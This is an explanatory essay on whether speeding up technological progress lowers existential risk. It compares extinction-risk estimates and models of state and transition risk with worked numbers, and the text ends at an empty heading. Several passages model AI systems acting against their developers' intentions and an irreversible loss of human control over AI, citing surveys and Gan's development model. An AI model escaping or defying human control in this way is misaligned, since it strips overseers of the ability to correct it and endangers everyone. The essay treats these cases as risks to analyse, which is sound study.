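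Nobody can check these forecasts for decades, so the organisers rewarded people partly for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this well tended to give lower risk estimates, but that may only show that superforecasters know one another's opinions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion barely moved either group towards the other. The tournament counted only events that left fewer than 5,000 people alive, which excludes a permanent collapse with more survivors.

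Converting a century's total risk into a yearly average hides how the risk changes over time. The superforecasters gave extinction a 0.01% chance by 2030, 0.3% by 2050 and 1% by 2100. That is about 0.001% a year up to 2030 and about 0.014% a year afterwards. A one-year advance removes the risk of the year in which it happens, so the average would overstate the benefit of progress made in the 2020s about tenfold. Ord's yearly average of 0.18% may also overstate the benefit of early progress, since much of his total comes from technologies that did not yet exist when he wrote.

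More recent surveys focus on AI, and their results depend heavily on who answers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question set no deadline, so we can't convert these estimates into a yearly rate. Among people who attended an event about AI risk at Harvard, the mean answer to nearly the same question was 50.5%.

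The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, reports a median estimate of 25% for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That comes to about 0.39% a year, but the 59 respondents were about to attend a summit on existential risk, and most people who attend such a summit already think the danger is large. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. They also disagreed about what disempowerment means, and one of them put the probability of extinction alone below 10%.

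In the largest recent forecasting exercise, experts estimated the risk of a lesser disaster, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of this survey, conducted in May and June 2026. The median expert gave such a disaster from any cause a 15% chance by 2100 if AI advances rapidly before 2030. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median for extinction was about three-tenths of their median for a disaster on this scale. If that ratio still holds, 15% implies an extinction risk of about 4.5%, or 0.06% a year. This conversion is crude and applies only if AI progress is rapid. The experts expected slower AI progress to be safer, which raises the separate question of whether progress itself creates the danger.

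### The yearly hazards compared

The table shows the gain from advancing progress by a year if progress would eventually remove each risk entirely. The gain in survival is a share of S, as before. The last column assumes that W is a million u₀, whatever the hazard. Estimates for longer periods appear as yearly averages.

| Risk and source | Yearly hazard (δ) | Gain in survival from a one-year advance | Value of the gain |
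|---|---|---|---|
| Alien contact, one fatal visit in a billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000001% | 0.001 u₀ |
| Flood basalts, if all are fatal | 1 in 20 million | 0.000005% | 0.05 u₀ |
| Asteroids over 1 km, if all are fatal | 1 in 12 million | 0.000008% | 0.08 u₀ |
| Natural pandemics, superforecasters | 1 in 4.3 million | 0.00002% | 0.2 u₀ |
| Natural pandemics, Ord | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | 1 u₀ |
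| All natural extinction risk, ceiling from the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 0.0001% | 1.1 u₀ |
| Natural disasters and aliens, Christiano's ceiling | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 100 u₀ |
| All extinction risk, superforecasters in 2022 | 1 in 7,800 | 0.013% | 130 u₀ |
| All extinction risk, experts in 2022 | 1 in 1,300 | 0.08% | 800 u₀ |
| All extinction risk, Stern's assumption | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 u₀ |
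| All existential risk, Ord | 1 in 550 | 0.18% | 1,800 u₀ |
| Extinction or disempowerment, AI safety leaders in 2026 | 1 in 260 | 0.39% | 3,900 u₀ |

If natural extinction is the only risk that progress removes, a year's advance is worth at most about 1.1 u₀ in a future of this size, hardly more than the ordinary year it skips. If the future were a thousand times as valuable, the maximum would be about 1,100 u₀. Human-made risk is so much larger that removing a small share of it would matter more. If later technology removed 1% of the hazard in Ord's estimate, and progress did not add to the rest, a year's advance would raise the chance of survival by about 0.0018%, sixteen times the most we could expect from ending all natural extinction risk.

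## What is lost when a year is skipped, and does the end come sooner?

A civilisation that skips ahead by a year never lives through the year it skips. If the yearly extinction risk is 0.01%, that loss is trivial compared with the risk avoided. At natural levels of risk, the loss is about as large as the risk avoided, so it matters whether humanity ever gets the year back. Toby Ord's 2024 Forethought paper, *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, argues that this depends on what eventually ends humanity.

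### A year at the start for a year at the end

Suppose humanity has five years left. Each year's value rises from 1 in the first year to 4 in the fourth, then stays at 4. A burst of progress puts everything a year ahead, so the first year has a value of 2.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| One year ahead, end on a fixed date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
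| One year ahead, end at a fixed stage of progress | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | – | 13 |

If the end comes on a fixed date, which Ord calls an exogenous end, humanity has five years either way. It loses a year worth 1 and gains a year worth 4, so the total value rises by 3.

An endogenous end arrives at a given stage of progress, for example soon after someone invents a weapon that nobody can survive. The advance then brings the end forward by a year too. Humanity lives through the same years as before except the first, so the total falls by 1. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album whose songs keep improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

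The same arithmetic works for a future of any length. Ord shows in his chapter on humanity's trajectory that an advance of one year changes the total by about

- uₑ − u₀ if the end is exogenous
- −u₀ if the end is endogenous

where uₑ is the value of the final year. The ups and downs in between make no difference. If civilisation has spread to so many worlds by the end that a year is worth a million of ours, an advance with an exogenous end gains almost a million u₀. With an endogenous end, it still loses one.

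Ord finds both kinds of ending very plausible, and gives examples of each:

- **Exogenous:** the Sun burns out, or a natural catastrophe such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption ends humanity.
- **Endogenous:** civilisation sinks under accumulated bureaucracy or decadence, uses up its resources too early, or destroys itself in a catastrophe such as nuclear war.

A natural catastrophe counts as an exogenous ending only if humanity could not survive it at any stage it might have reached by then. An advance that let engineers deflect an otherwise fatal asteroid could postpone the end of humanity by far more than a year.

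Ord doesn't try to estimate which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He complains that its advocates rarely consider the question. Historians can show that progress has made lives longer, freer and more prosperous, but lives improve in both of his cases, so we can't use this evidence to determine which one we are in.

He does suggest one promising way to defend the case for progress. If the end is exogenous with probability p, the expected gain from an advance is p × uₑ − u₀, where uₑ is the value of a final year and u₀ is the value of a present one. If the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, the advance is worthwhile when p is above 10%.

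### Can impatience rescue the argument?

Ord thinks economists have overlooked the problem partly because their models often run forever. In an endless future, an advance can always bring forward another later year, so no one ever has to lose a year. He finds this troublingly similar to a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones.

Many economic models also discount future well-being itself. Suppose each year in the five-year example counts 10% less than the one before it. With an endogenous end, the advance raises the discounted total from 10.77 to 10.86, so it now looks slightly beneficial, even though it still lowers the undiscounted total from 14 units of value to 13.

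Ord objects that this justifies progress by "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". The apparent gain comes entirely from giving less weight to the people who live last. Someone can consistently give those people less weight, but can't then recommend the advance as a benefit to future generations.

### Adding the risk of the skipped year

In the five-year example, humanity is certain to survive the year it skips. Suppose instead that the first year ends with a 10% chance of extinction, and that the final end is endogenous. At the normal pace, humanity gets the first year, worth 1, and then has a 90% chance of getting the remaining years, worth 13, for an expected total of 12.7. If it skips the first year, it gets the 13 for certain. The advance is now worth 0.3, even though the final end still comes a year sooner.

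We can write this for a future of any length. Let W₁ be the value of the future from next year onwards if humanity survives this year. Then

W = u₀ + (1 − δ₀) × W₁

If both the quality of life and the hazard rate depend only on the stage of progress, a one-year leap gives humanity W₁ immediately. The gain is

W₁ − W = (δ₀W − u₀) / (1 − δ₀)

For a small hazard rate the denominator is almost exactly 1, so a year of progress is worth about

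δ₀W − u₀

This is the value of the risk avoided minus the value of the year skipped. It requires W to be finite, but the danger doesn't have to end suddenly, and the hazard rate doesn't have to follow any particular path.

The result also follows from equation 36 in the 2024 paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner:

v̇ = (ρ + δ)v − u

Here v is the expected value of the future for a civilisation that has survived so far, v̇ is its rate of change, u is the value of the present year and ρ is the discount rate. The economists use the equation to calculate how much consumption a society should give up for safety. Without discounting, ρ is zero and v̇ = δv − u. If v depends only on the stage of progress, moving a year ahead changes v by about δ₀W − u₀.

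Impatience also makes an advance look better, because ρ and δ appear in the equation only as a sum. A discount rate of 2% therefore affects the result exactly as an extra 2% yearly extinction risk would. The two are morally very different, since extinction risk lowers the expected value of future lives by making them less likely to happen, while impatience gives them less weight even if they do.

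Ord's endogenous result is the case where this year's extinction risk, δ₀, is zero, so skipping the year avoids no risk and loses u₀. Ord allows that when there is risk to avoid, avoiding it can outweigh this loss, so the two arguments are compatible. Ord has mentioned an unpublished extension of his framework that adds the probability of surviving to each future date.

The table shows the value of a one-year advance in present years, for futures of different sizes.

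| Hazard rate this year (δ₀) | W = 10,000 u₀ | W = 1 million u₀ | W = 1 billion u₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 in 2 million | −0.995 | −0.5 | +499 |
| 1 in 870,000 | −0.99 | +0.15 | +1,148 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | +99 | +99,999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | +9 | +999 | +999,999 |

If W is a million present years, Christiano's yearly extinction risk of 0.01% makes the advance worth about 99 present years. The survival of the genus *Homo* implies an upper bound on natural risk of 1 in 870,000 per year, which makes the advance worth about eight weeks. At the best guess for natural risk, about 1 in 2 million per year, the advance loses half a year. So if natural risk is the only risk, we can't be sure that an advance does any good unless W is well above a million present years.

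An advance breaks even when δ₀W = u₀, or W = u₀/δ₀. The future would have this value if life stayed exactly as good and as dangerous as it is now. At a hazard rate of 0.01% a year, humanity would then last 10,000 years on average, and its future would be worth 10,000 u₀. Skipping a year would achieve nothing, because the next year would be just like this one. An advance is worthwhile if later stages are safer, better to live in, or both, so that the future is worth more than u₀/δ₀.

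### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that everything depends on the stage humanity has reached. If the far end of history has a fixed date, such as the death of the Sun, while the dangers before it still depend on progress, humanity gets an extra year at the end if it survives that long. The gain is then about

δ₀W − u₀ + S × uₑ

where S is the chance of surviving until that date. With no risk along the way, δ₀ is zero and S is 1, which gives Ord's exogenous result, uₑ − u₀. If S is 90% and the final year is ten times as good as the present one, the extra term adds 9 u₀. That hardly matters at a hazard rate of 0.01%, but it outweighs everything else at natural rates of risk when W is a million present years.

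The error is more serious if this year's danger depends on the calendar. For example, a comet might have a 0.01% chance of hitting the Earth this December, with neither this year's technology nor next year's able to deflect it. Advancing technology by a year wouldn't avoid that risk, so if W is a million present years, the formula would overstate the value of the advance by about 100 present years.

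Some natural dangers are equally likely every year and may never go away. Suppose such a danger has a 1 in a million chance of ending humanity each year forever, and that life soon becomes ten times as good as it is now. Humanity can expect to last about a million years, so W is about 10 million u₀ and the formula gives a gain of 9 u₀. Ord's exogenous result is also 9 u₀, because humanity swaps a year worth u₀ for one worth 10 u₀. The methods agree because, with a constant yearly risk, the chance of surviving a given number of years is the same from any starting date. Here δ₀W does not represent a better chance of lasting safety, because the danger never ends.

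Faster progress can be disastrous if protection improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of the pace of technology. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard rate rises in proportion to technology, while policies and safety tools reduce it by a factor of (1 + t)² after t years. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of lasting survival. If a permanent acceleration makes technology grow like (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of lasting survival is zero.

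The formula also fails if this year's danger comes from taking the next steps in technology, such as running a hazardous experiment. A civilisation that leaps ahead still takes those steps, so it runs the same risk and loses the year. The advance then reduces total value by about u₀, however large W is.

### What if progress is random?

Real progress does not follow a smooth curve. In the online discussion of Ord's paper, one commenter tested the argument on a model in which progress moves randomly and can stall or go backwards. In the model, the chance of extinction and what may happen next both depend only on the current level of progress.

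The expected value of the future from the current level, q₀, is the sum of what humanity enjoys before it first reaches a slightly higher level, q₁, and what it enjoys afterwards. Jumping straight to q₁ removes the first part. The commenter therefore concluded that the jump makes the future worse if life at the current level is good.

The commenter soon noticed that humanity might go extinct before reaching q₁, and corrected the equation to

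V(q₁) = (V(q₀) − B) / P

where V is the expected value of the future from each level, B is the expected value enjoyed before reaching q₁, and P is the probability of reaching it. They thought that the original conclusion would still hold if P was close to 1.

That isn't enough when the future is very large. Suppose V(q₀) is a million present years, B is one year and P is 99.99%. Then V(q₁) is about 1,000,099 years, so the jump gains 99 years instead of losing one. The commenter's corrected equation is the exact formula from before, with u₀ in place of B and 1 − δ₀ in place of P. It supports Ord's conclusion only if the chance of extinction on the way to q₁, multiplied by the value of the whole future, is still small.

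Randomness can change the size of the gain. If progress often stalls, so that humanity would take five years on average to reach q₁, a jump skips about five years of life and five years of danger. With the same yearly risk, the gain is about 495 present years. But the break-even hazard rate is almost unchanged, because the delay multiplies both the loss from skipped life and the benefit from skipped danger by about five.

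Another participant objected that no real policy causes a sudden jump, and that humanity would enjoy some value during the transition. The commenter replied that a gradual speedup still loses value, just less of it. The same is true of the risk. Once civilisation is a full year ahead, both totals are about the same as for a sudden one-year jump.

### Doubts that the lead will last

The participant who objected to sudden jumps also doubted that anything we do today could noticeably change the expected value of the world more than a few centuries from now. Ord answered that the quality of life in the year 3000 will depend mainly on what civilisation has achieved by then, and hardly at all on the date. The participant accepted that the conclusion follows, but thought the premise too unlikely and too hard to test to guide real decisions.

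Ord's chapter also covers leads that fade. If the extinction risk doesn't change, a one-year lead that disappears at some later date replaces a year at today's quality with a year at that later date's quality. A lead that disappears a century from now, when life is three times as good as today, is therefore worth 2 u₀. This value doesn't depend on how humanity eventually ends. If life will one day peak and then decline, a lead that lasts until the peak is better than a permanent one, because it doesn't bring the decline forward.

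One reader of Ord's summary of the chapter thought that advanced AI might shorten the wait for every later milestone so much that earlier work in other fields would be almost pointless, which Ord called a great point. If AI systems could do a year's research in a week, a laboratory that was a year ahead when they arrived would soon be only a week ahead. It would keep the full year's lead only if the AI itself arrived a year earlier. Ord thinks it plausible that advancing AI would bring roughly everything else forward too.

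### Betting on the worlds that matter most

An advance can do a great deal of good even if the end date is fixed. In the five-year example, it raises the total by 3, although humanity gets no extra time. This weakens the reason one commenter gave when asking whether it would be prudent to assume an endogenous end, which was that nobody can postpone an exogenous one.

The essay *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* takes the opposite view. It argues that if humanity dies of its own technology (an endogenous end), it probably died early, before spreading far, and with poor judgement and government. A civilisation that lasts until an external cause ends it (an exogenous end) is likely to be far larger and better. Even if the two endings are equally likely, most of the expected value is then in the exogenous worlds, where faster progress helps. The essay adds that this argument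 would fail if endogenous worlds were, say, 15 times as likely and exogenous ones only 10 times as valuable.

The essay acknowledges that this comparison assumes our actions have the same leverage in both kinds of world. In Ord's model, the value of an advance depends on uₑ and u₀, not on a world's total value. If exogenous worlds are ten times as valuable only because they last ten times as long, and their final year is no better than the present one, an advance gains nothing in them. The argument is much stronger if civilisation grows, because a civilisation spread across many planets could have an extremely valuable final year.

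If skipping a year avoids some extinction risk, a longer future makes the advance more valuable, because it raises δ₀W. How much more valuable depends on what extinction would destroy. In a comment on Ord's summary, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested that someone could reasonably put a 90% chance on another technological species evolving if humans died out. If that species would create as much value as we would, extinction would destroy only about a tenth of W on average. At a hazard rate of 0.01%, the gain from a year's advance would then fall from 99 present years to about 9. At a rate of 1 in 870,000, it would become a loss of almost 0.9 years. Ord replied that his framework leaves out the value created by independent successors, but that it should count our effect on whether they arise.

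### When the present year is bad, or progress is fragile

One reader of the paper believed that the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the value of human lives today, and that progress will eventually end factory farming. On this view u₀ is negative, so skipping the year is a benefit even without extinction risk. Ord agreed that this could be correct, though it differs greatly from the usual case for progress, whose advocates tend to think life today is good.

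Another reader, long sceptical of general arguments for progress, said one of the strongest they had heard in debates was that progress protects against decline. On this argument, societies rarely stand still for long, and one that stops advancing may start to decay within decades or centuries, leaving it more exposed to natural and human-made disasters. The reader was not convinced overall, but found the case against general progress being exceptionally good less decisive than it had seemed a few years earlier. Ord's paper accepts that progress may be better than stasis, and worth protecting if it is fragile. The formula can't settle whether progress prevents decay, because it compares a path with the same path a year ahead, whereas decay would put humanity on a different path. As the reader pointed out, even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that general progress is better than none,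 not how fast it should be.

In the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises existential risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. A society growing more slowly than that can speed up and gain both more consumption and a better chance of survival, but accelerating past that rate would add to the danger.

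## What if progress itself creates the danger?

Technology creates many of the dangers that more technology might remove. For this reason, Christiano expected faster progress to bring humanity's problems forward almost as fast as the solutions. *The value of prosperity* (Christiano 2013), which considers the effects of a 1% rise in everyone's income, separates disasters that are byproducts of productive activity from those that are not. Being richer would not change when an asteroid arrives, but building a new kind of laboratory sooner would bring forward any accident in it.

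Suppose a terrible weapon becomes possible after 50 more years of progress, and a defence against it after 80. If a burst of progress this year puts civilisation a year ahead, the weapon arrives in year 49 and the defence in year 79. Humanity is exposed to the weapon for 30 years either way, so the burst doesn't change that danger. Christiano is right about problems that are entirely in the future, since a one-year advance removes only this year's hazard.

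The example assumes that the danger builds up over the 30 years, rather than coming all at once from the weapon's first test.

### State risk and transition risk

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state risks and transition risks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk accrues for every year humanity spends in a given condition. If no one tries to deflect it, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could happen. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from moving to a new condition, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes.

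Human-made dangers can be state risks or transition risks. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk because a war could start in any year that they exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples of transition risk include frontier virology experiments and building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. A single technology can pose both kinds of risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models AI development and treats the danger from an AI system already in use as a state risk, since each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a more capable system, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds a transition risk.

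State risks give humanity a reason to hurry towards safety, but transition risks give no general reason to hurry or to wait. There may still be particular reasons, such as needing time to prepare.

### Getting through a dangerous period faster

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, all risk is state risk, so cumulative risk depends on how long humanity spends at each level of technology. In the following example, humanity goes through three stages and is safe afterwards.

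| Stage | Yearly hazard | Years at normal pace | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising danger | 0.02% | 50 | 0.01 |
| Peak | 0.2% | 50 | 0.10 |
| Growing safety | 0.04% | 50 | 0.02 |
| Total | | 150 | 0.13 |

Suppose progress doubles in speed during the first stage and then returns to normal. Humanity reaches the peak after 25 years instead of 50, so its cumulative risk over the first 50 years is 0.055, more than five times the 0.01 it would have faced at the normal pace. But the peak still lasts 50 years and the first stage is 25 years shorter, so total risk falls from 0.13 to 0.125.

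Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this the "illusion of risky growth" in slides for a 2025 conference. Doubling the speed during the peak instead would save 0.05, ten times as much.

A temporary burst can't help if cumulative risk is infinite, but a permanent acceleration sometimes can. Suppose technology starts at level 1 and rises by one level every century, and the yearly hazard is 0.1% divided by the level. The hazard keeps falling, but too slowly for cumulative risk to stay finite. Humanity has about a 40% chance of lasting a million years and no chance of lasting forever. If technology instead rises through the square numbers, reaching level 4 after one century and level 9 after two, cumulative risk converges to 0.1 and humanity has a 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

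All this rests on the strong assumption that each technology level has a fixed hazard. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a critique of an earlier version of the model, points out that ideas in academic papers do no direct damage. A civilisation could know how to make nuclear weapons and never build any. The hazard at a given level would then depend on what people do with their knowledge, so they could lower the hazard without moving to a higher or lower level.

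### Standing still

If progress stopped today, the state risk from existing technology would continue. At a constant hazard rate, the chance of survival falls towards zero over time, however small the rate. At 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. At 0.01% a year, the same odds apply to 10,000 and 100,000 years. Lasting survival is possible only if the hazard rate keeps falling, which stagnation would not bring about.

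Aschenbrenner, in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, concluded that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". The first half follows from the arithmetic whenever the present hazard is above zero. The second half holds only if more advanced technology is safer, which the arithmetic can't establish. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* agrees that standing still is not safe by default, but makes the more modest claim that we are weighing one set of risks against another, and that the dangers of stasis are not always greater.

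Even if extinction is certain, it may be very distant. Suppose progress will eventually raise the annual extinction risk from 0.01% to a permanent 0.1%. Extinction is certain at either level, but humanity would last about 10,000 years on average if it stayed at the lower one, and not much more than 1,000 once it reached the higher one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in such cases, even though the probability of lasting survival is zero either way.

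### A much higher peak ahead

The case for continued technological progress looks weaker if extinction risk is low today but will be much higher later. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raised this objection with advanced AI in mind. The commenter suggested that if humanity is still at the foot of a very high mountain of risk, stagnation might be better than climbing it.

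That can be true, and we can work out how dangerous progress would have to be. Suppose today's hazard is 0.01% a year. Stopping here forever gives humanity 10,000 years on average, worth 10,000 u₀. If getting through the dangerous period leads to a million safe years as good as the present one, continuing is worth about a million u₀ multiplied by the chance of surviving that period. The two options are equal when that chance is 1%, which means yearly hazards that add up to about 4.6, such as an average of 4.6% a year for a century. Few of the estimates of existential risk discussed earlier are anywhere near that high.

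The answer depends heavily on today's hazard and on how much the future is worth. With a present hazard of one in a million a year, stopping would be worth about a million u₀, and no risky crossing could beat that. If the future beyond the mountain were instead worth a billion u₀, a 0.1% chance of getting across would match the value of stopping, even at that hazard.

So the height of the peak can justify stopping for good, but it does not justify going slowly if humanity will pass the peak anyway and all the risk is state risk. Slowing down would then only add years at the present hazard before the same peak. A halt of 500 years at 0.01% a year, for example, would add 0.05 to cumulative risk. The commenter asked whether humanity could flatten the curve by devoting more of its resources to safety. That would change the hazard at each level of technology, whereas the model only varies how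 quickly humanity passes through those levels.

A permanent halt would be hard to maintain because everyone who could make progress, in every country and every generation, would have to refrain from it. If the halt has even a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it lasts a century on average, and the comparison with 10,000 quiet years no longer applies.

Concern for people alive today could favour delay, because faster progress may raise the hazard during their lifetimes. But *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his argument that speed is attractive on this view, because people alive today will probably die within a century unless advanced technology saves them.

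### When each new step carries a risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider hazards that depend on the speed of progress. In the version without any policy response, the hazard rate is

δ = c × A^α × Ȧ^ζ

where A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the speed at which it advances, and c is a constant. The exponent α determines whether later technologies are more or less dangerous to develop than earlier ones. The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how strongly the hazard responds to speed. If ζ is zero, speed doesn't affect the yearly hazard and we are back to pure state risk.

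As before, the time spent at each level of technology is 1/Ȧ. This gives

X = ∫ c × A^α × Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA

Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the number of years, so it multiplies cumulative risk by 2^(ζ−1). Suppose a period of progress takes 100 years at the normal pace, with a hazard of 0.1% a year and therefore a cumulative risk of 0.1. At double the speed it takes 50 years, with these results:

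| ζ | Yearly hazard at double speed | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 0.07 | 93.2% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.10 | 90.5% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 0.14 | 86.8% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.20 | 81.9% |

Faster progress therefore lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

The middle case is the natural one if progress consists of separate experiments, each with its own fixed chance of disaster. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might destroy the civilisation that draws it. Drawing twice as fast doubles the risk each year but doesn't change the total risk from a given number of draws. A value above 1 would make sense if experiments were more dangerous when done together. For instance, if inspectors can examine ten new technologies a year and twenty arrive, ten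 go unexamined.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't estimate ζ, and they say their analysis is in no sense a thorough study of transition risk. They find that if society responds to danger by spending enough on safety, faster progress can lower total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. Without such a response, the effect of faster progress depends on ζ, which nobody has measured.

History doesn't settle the matter either. If technology has grown at a roughly constant percentage rate for a long time while the hazard has risen, a faster pace can't explain the rise. On the transition-risk view, each proportional advance must have become more dangerous. That reflects the kind of technology humanity is now developing and doesn't determine ζ.

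### Russian roulette

The economist Charles Jones modelled dangerous technology as a game of "Russian roulette" in 2016, and revisited the problem in a 2024 model of AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that both models amount to the case where ζ = 1 and α = −1. The hazard is then proportional to the percentage growth rate, so each doubling of technology carries the same risk however long it takes.

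Suppose each doubling carries a 1% risk of extinction. Ten doublings take about 350 years at 2% growth and about 175 years at 4%, but the total risk is about 9.6% either way. It would be lower only if growth stopped before the tenth doubling.

Whether to stop growing depends on how much each doubling of consumption improves life. Suppose that consumption, C, starts at 2, a year of life is worth 1 − 1/C, each doubling carries a 1% risk of losing everything, and a civilisation that stops growing is perfectly safe. Life at C = 2 is then half as good as it could ever be. The first doubling raises the value of every future year from 0.5 to 0.75, which is easily worth the risk. The doubling from 32 to 64 raises it by 1.6%, which is still worth the risk. The doubling from 64 to 128 would raise it by only 0.8%, so a civilisation that wants the best expected future should stop at 64.

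Jones reaches the same kind of conclusion. If the benefit of further consumption fades quickly enough, the best plan is to grow up to some finite level and then stop. Before that point, the speed of growth doesn't affect cumulative risk. (In the more general model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that stopping entirely is the best plan only in a knife-edge case, so the exact advice to stop depends on Jones's particular assumptions.)

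Under pure transition risk, slowing progress can therefore have the opposite effect from stopping it, though people often treat the two as weaker and stronger versions of the same policy. Stopping eliminates the risk because it prevents all later experiments. If progress only slows, humanity still develops every technology in the end, and the total risk is higher if ζ is below 1. With ζ at 0.5, for example, progress at a hundredth of the normal speed carries ten times the cumulative risk.

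Faster progress loses its value only if the technology humanity already has is perfectly safe. Suppose that the civilisation at C = 64 also faces a state risk of 0.1% a year, and that ten more doublings would end that risk. If it stops growing, it can expect to last about 1,000 years. If it continues at 2% growth, it faces the 9.6% transition risk and about 350 years of state risk, and has a 64% chance of reaching lasting safety. At 4% growth, that chance is 76%.

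### The growth rate that minimises risk

The two risks can pull in opposite directions. Suppose the yearly hazard is

0.001 + 0.625g²

where g is the growth rate of technology. The first term is a state risk of 0.1% a year. The second is a transition risk that rises with the square of speed, so ζ is 2. Suppose also that the danger ends after an amount of progress that takes 100 years at 2% growth.

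| Growth rate | Dangerous years | State risk | Transition risk | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 0.2125 | 80.9% |
| 2% | 100 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 88.2% |
| 4% | 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 90.5% |
| 8% | 25 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 88.2% |
| 16% | 12.5 | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0.2125 | 80.9% |

Humanity spends too long exposed to the state risk if growth is slow, and takes its steps too recklessly if growth is fast. The safest growth rate is 4%, and a rate of 2% is as dangerous as a rate of 8%.

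The general result in the December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper is that with zero growth the danger never ends and cumulative risk is infinite. In a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk, and the growth rate that minimises total risk can be finite. They add that this rate remains positive "as long as there is any state risk at all".

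The safest growth rate may be positive but very low. If we keep the transition risk in the example and lower the state risk from 0.1% to 0.01% a year, the safest rate falls from 4% to about 1.3%. If the only state risk is natural, at the ceiling implied by the fossil record of 1 in 870,000 a year, the safest rate is about 0.14%. A world growing at 2% would then be growing about fifteen times faster than the safest rate, though never growing at all would be worse. The abstract's claim that the safest rate "may easily be high" holds only if the state risk is substantial or the transition risk responds weakly to speed.

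The same reasoning changes the value of a one-year advance. Call the yearly state risk s and the yearly transition risk k, both at the present speed. If progress runs slightly faster for a while until civilisation is a year ahead, cumulative risk falls by about

s − (ζ − 1) × k

When ζ is 1, the advance does not change transition risk and removes one year's state risk. In the example at 2% growth, state risk s is 0.1%, transition risk k is 0.025% and ζ is 2, so the advance lowers cumulative risk by 0.075 percentage points. If the future is worth a million u₀, the gain is about 750 u₀. At 4% growth, the advance has no effect on cumulative risk. At 8%, it raises cumulative risk by 0.3 percentage points, a loss of about 3,000 u₀.

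A sudden advance is worse than a gradual one when ζ is above 1, so the instant leap used to simplify the state-risk argument would be the most dangerous way to get ahead. In the example with 2% growth, gaining a one-year lead over ten years at 110% of normal speed lowers cumulative risk by 0.0725 percentage points. Gaining it in one year at double speed lowers the risk by 0.05 points, and gaining it in three months at five times normal speed raises the risk by 0.025 points.

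### Slowing down now and catching up later

Gan's model applies this accounting to AI. It covers the period from when AI can automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Both numbers are judgements that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

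Suppose safety research achieves nothing, so that slowing down changes only the time spent at each level of capability. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of a laboratory's computing power, compared with the half it would use at full speed. The period then lasts 30 months instead of 18. The transition risk is unchanged because the laboratory takes the same steps, but the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous system, so the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points.

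A complete pause can have the opposite effect. If the laboratory pauses for a year at the very beginning, only its least capable system is in use, so the state risk is low. Its computing power quadruples during that year, which in the model doubles the speed of research, so the laboratory later passes through the more dangerous levels more quickly. Waiting adds about 0.03 to cumulative risk and the faster passage removes about 0.20, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the probability, because the laboratory then waits with a much more dangerous system.

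In effect, the early pause works by making later progress faster. Gan assumes that transition risk is proportional to speed (ζ = 1). If risk rises more steeply than that, the rush after the pause could add more risk than the shorter exposure removes. This is the concern of people who worry about an "overhang" of unused computing power. Gan's results also change greatly if the laboratory uses the extra time for effective safety research, because safety then keeps improving while the technology is paused.

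### How much of today's danger is state risk?

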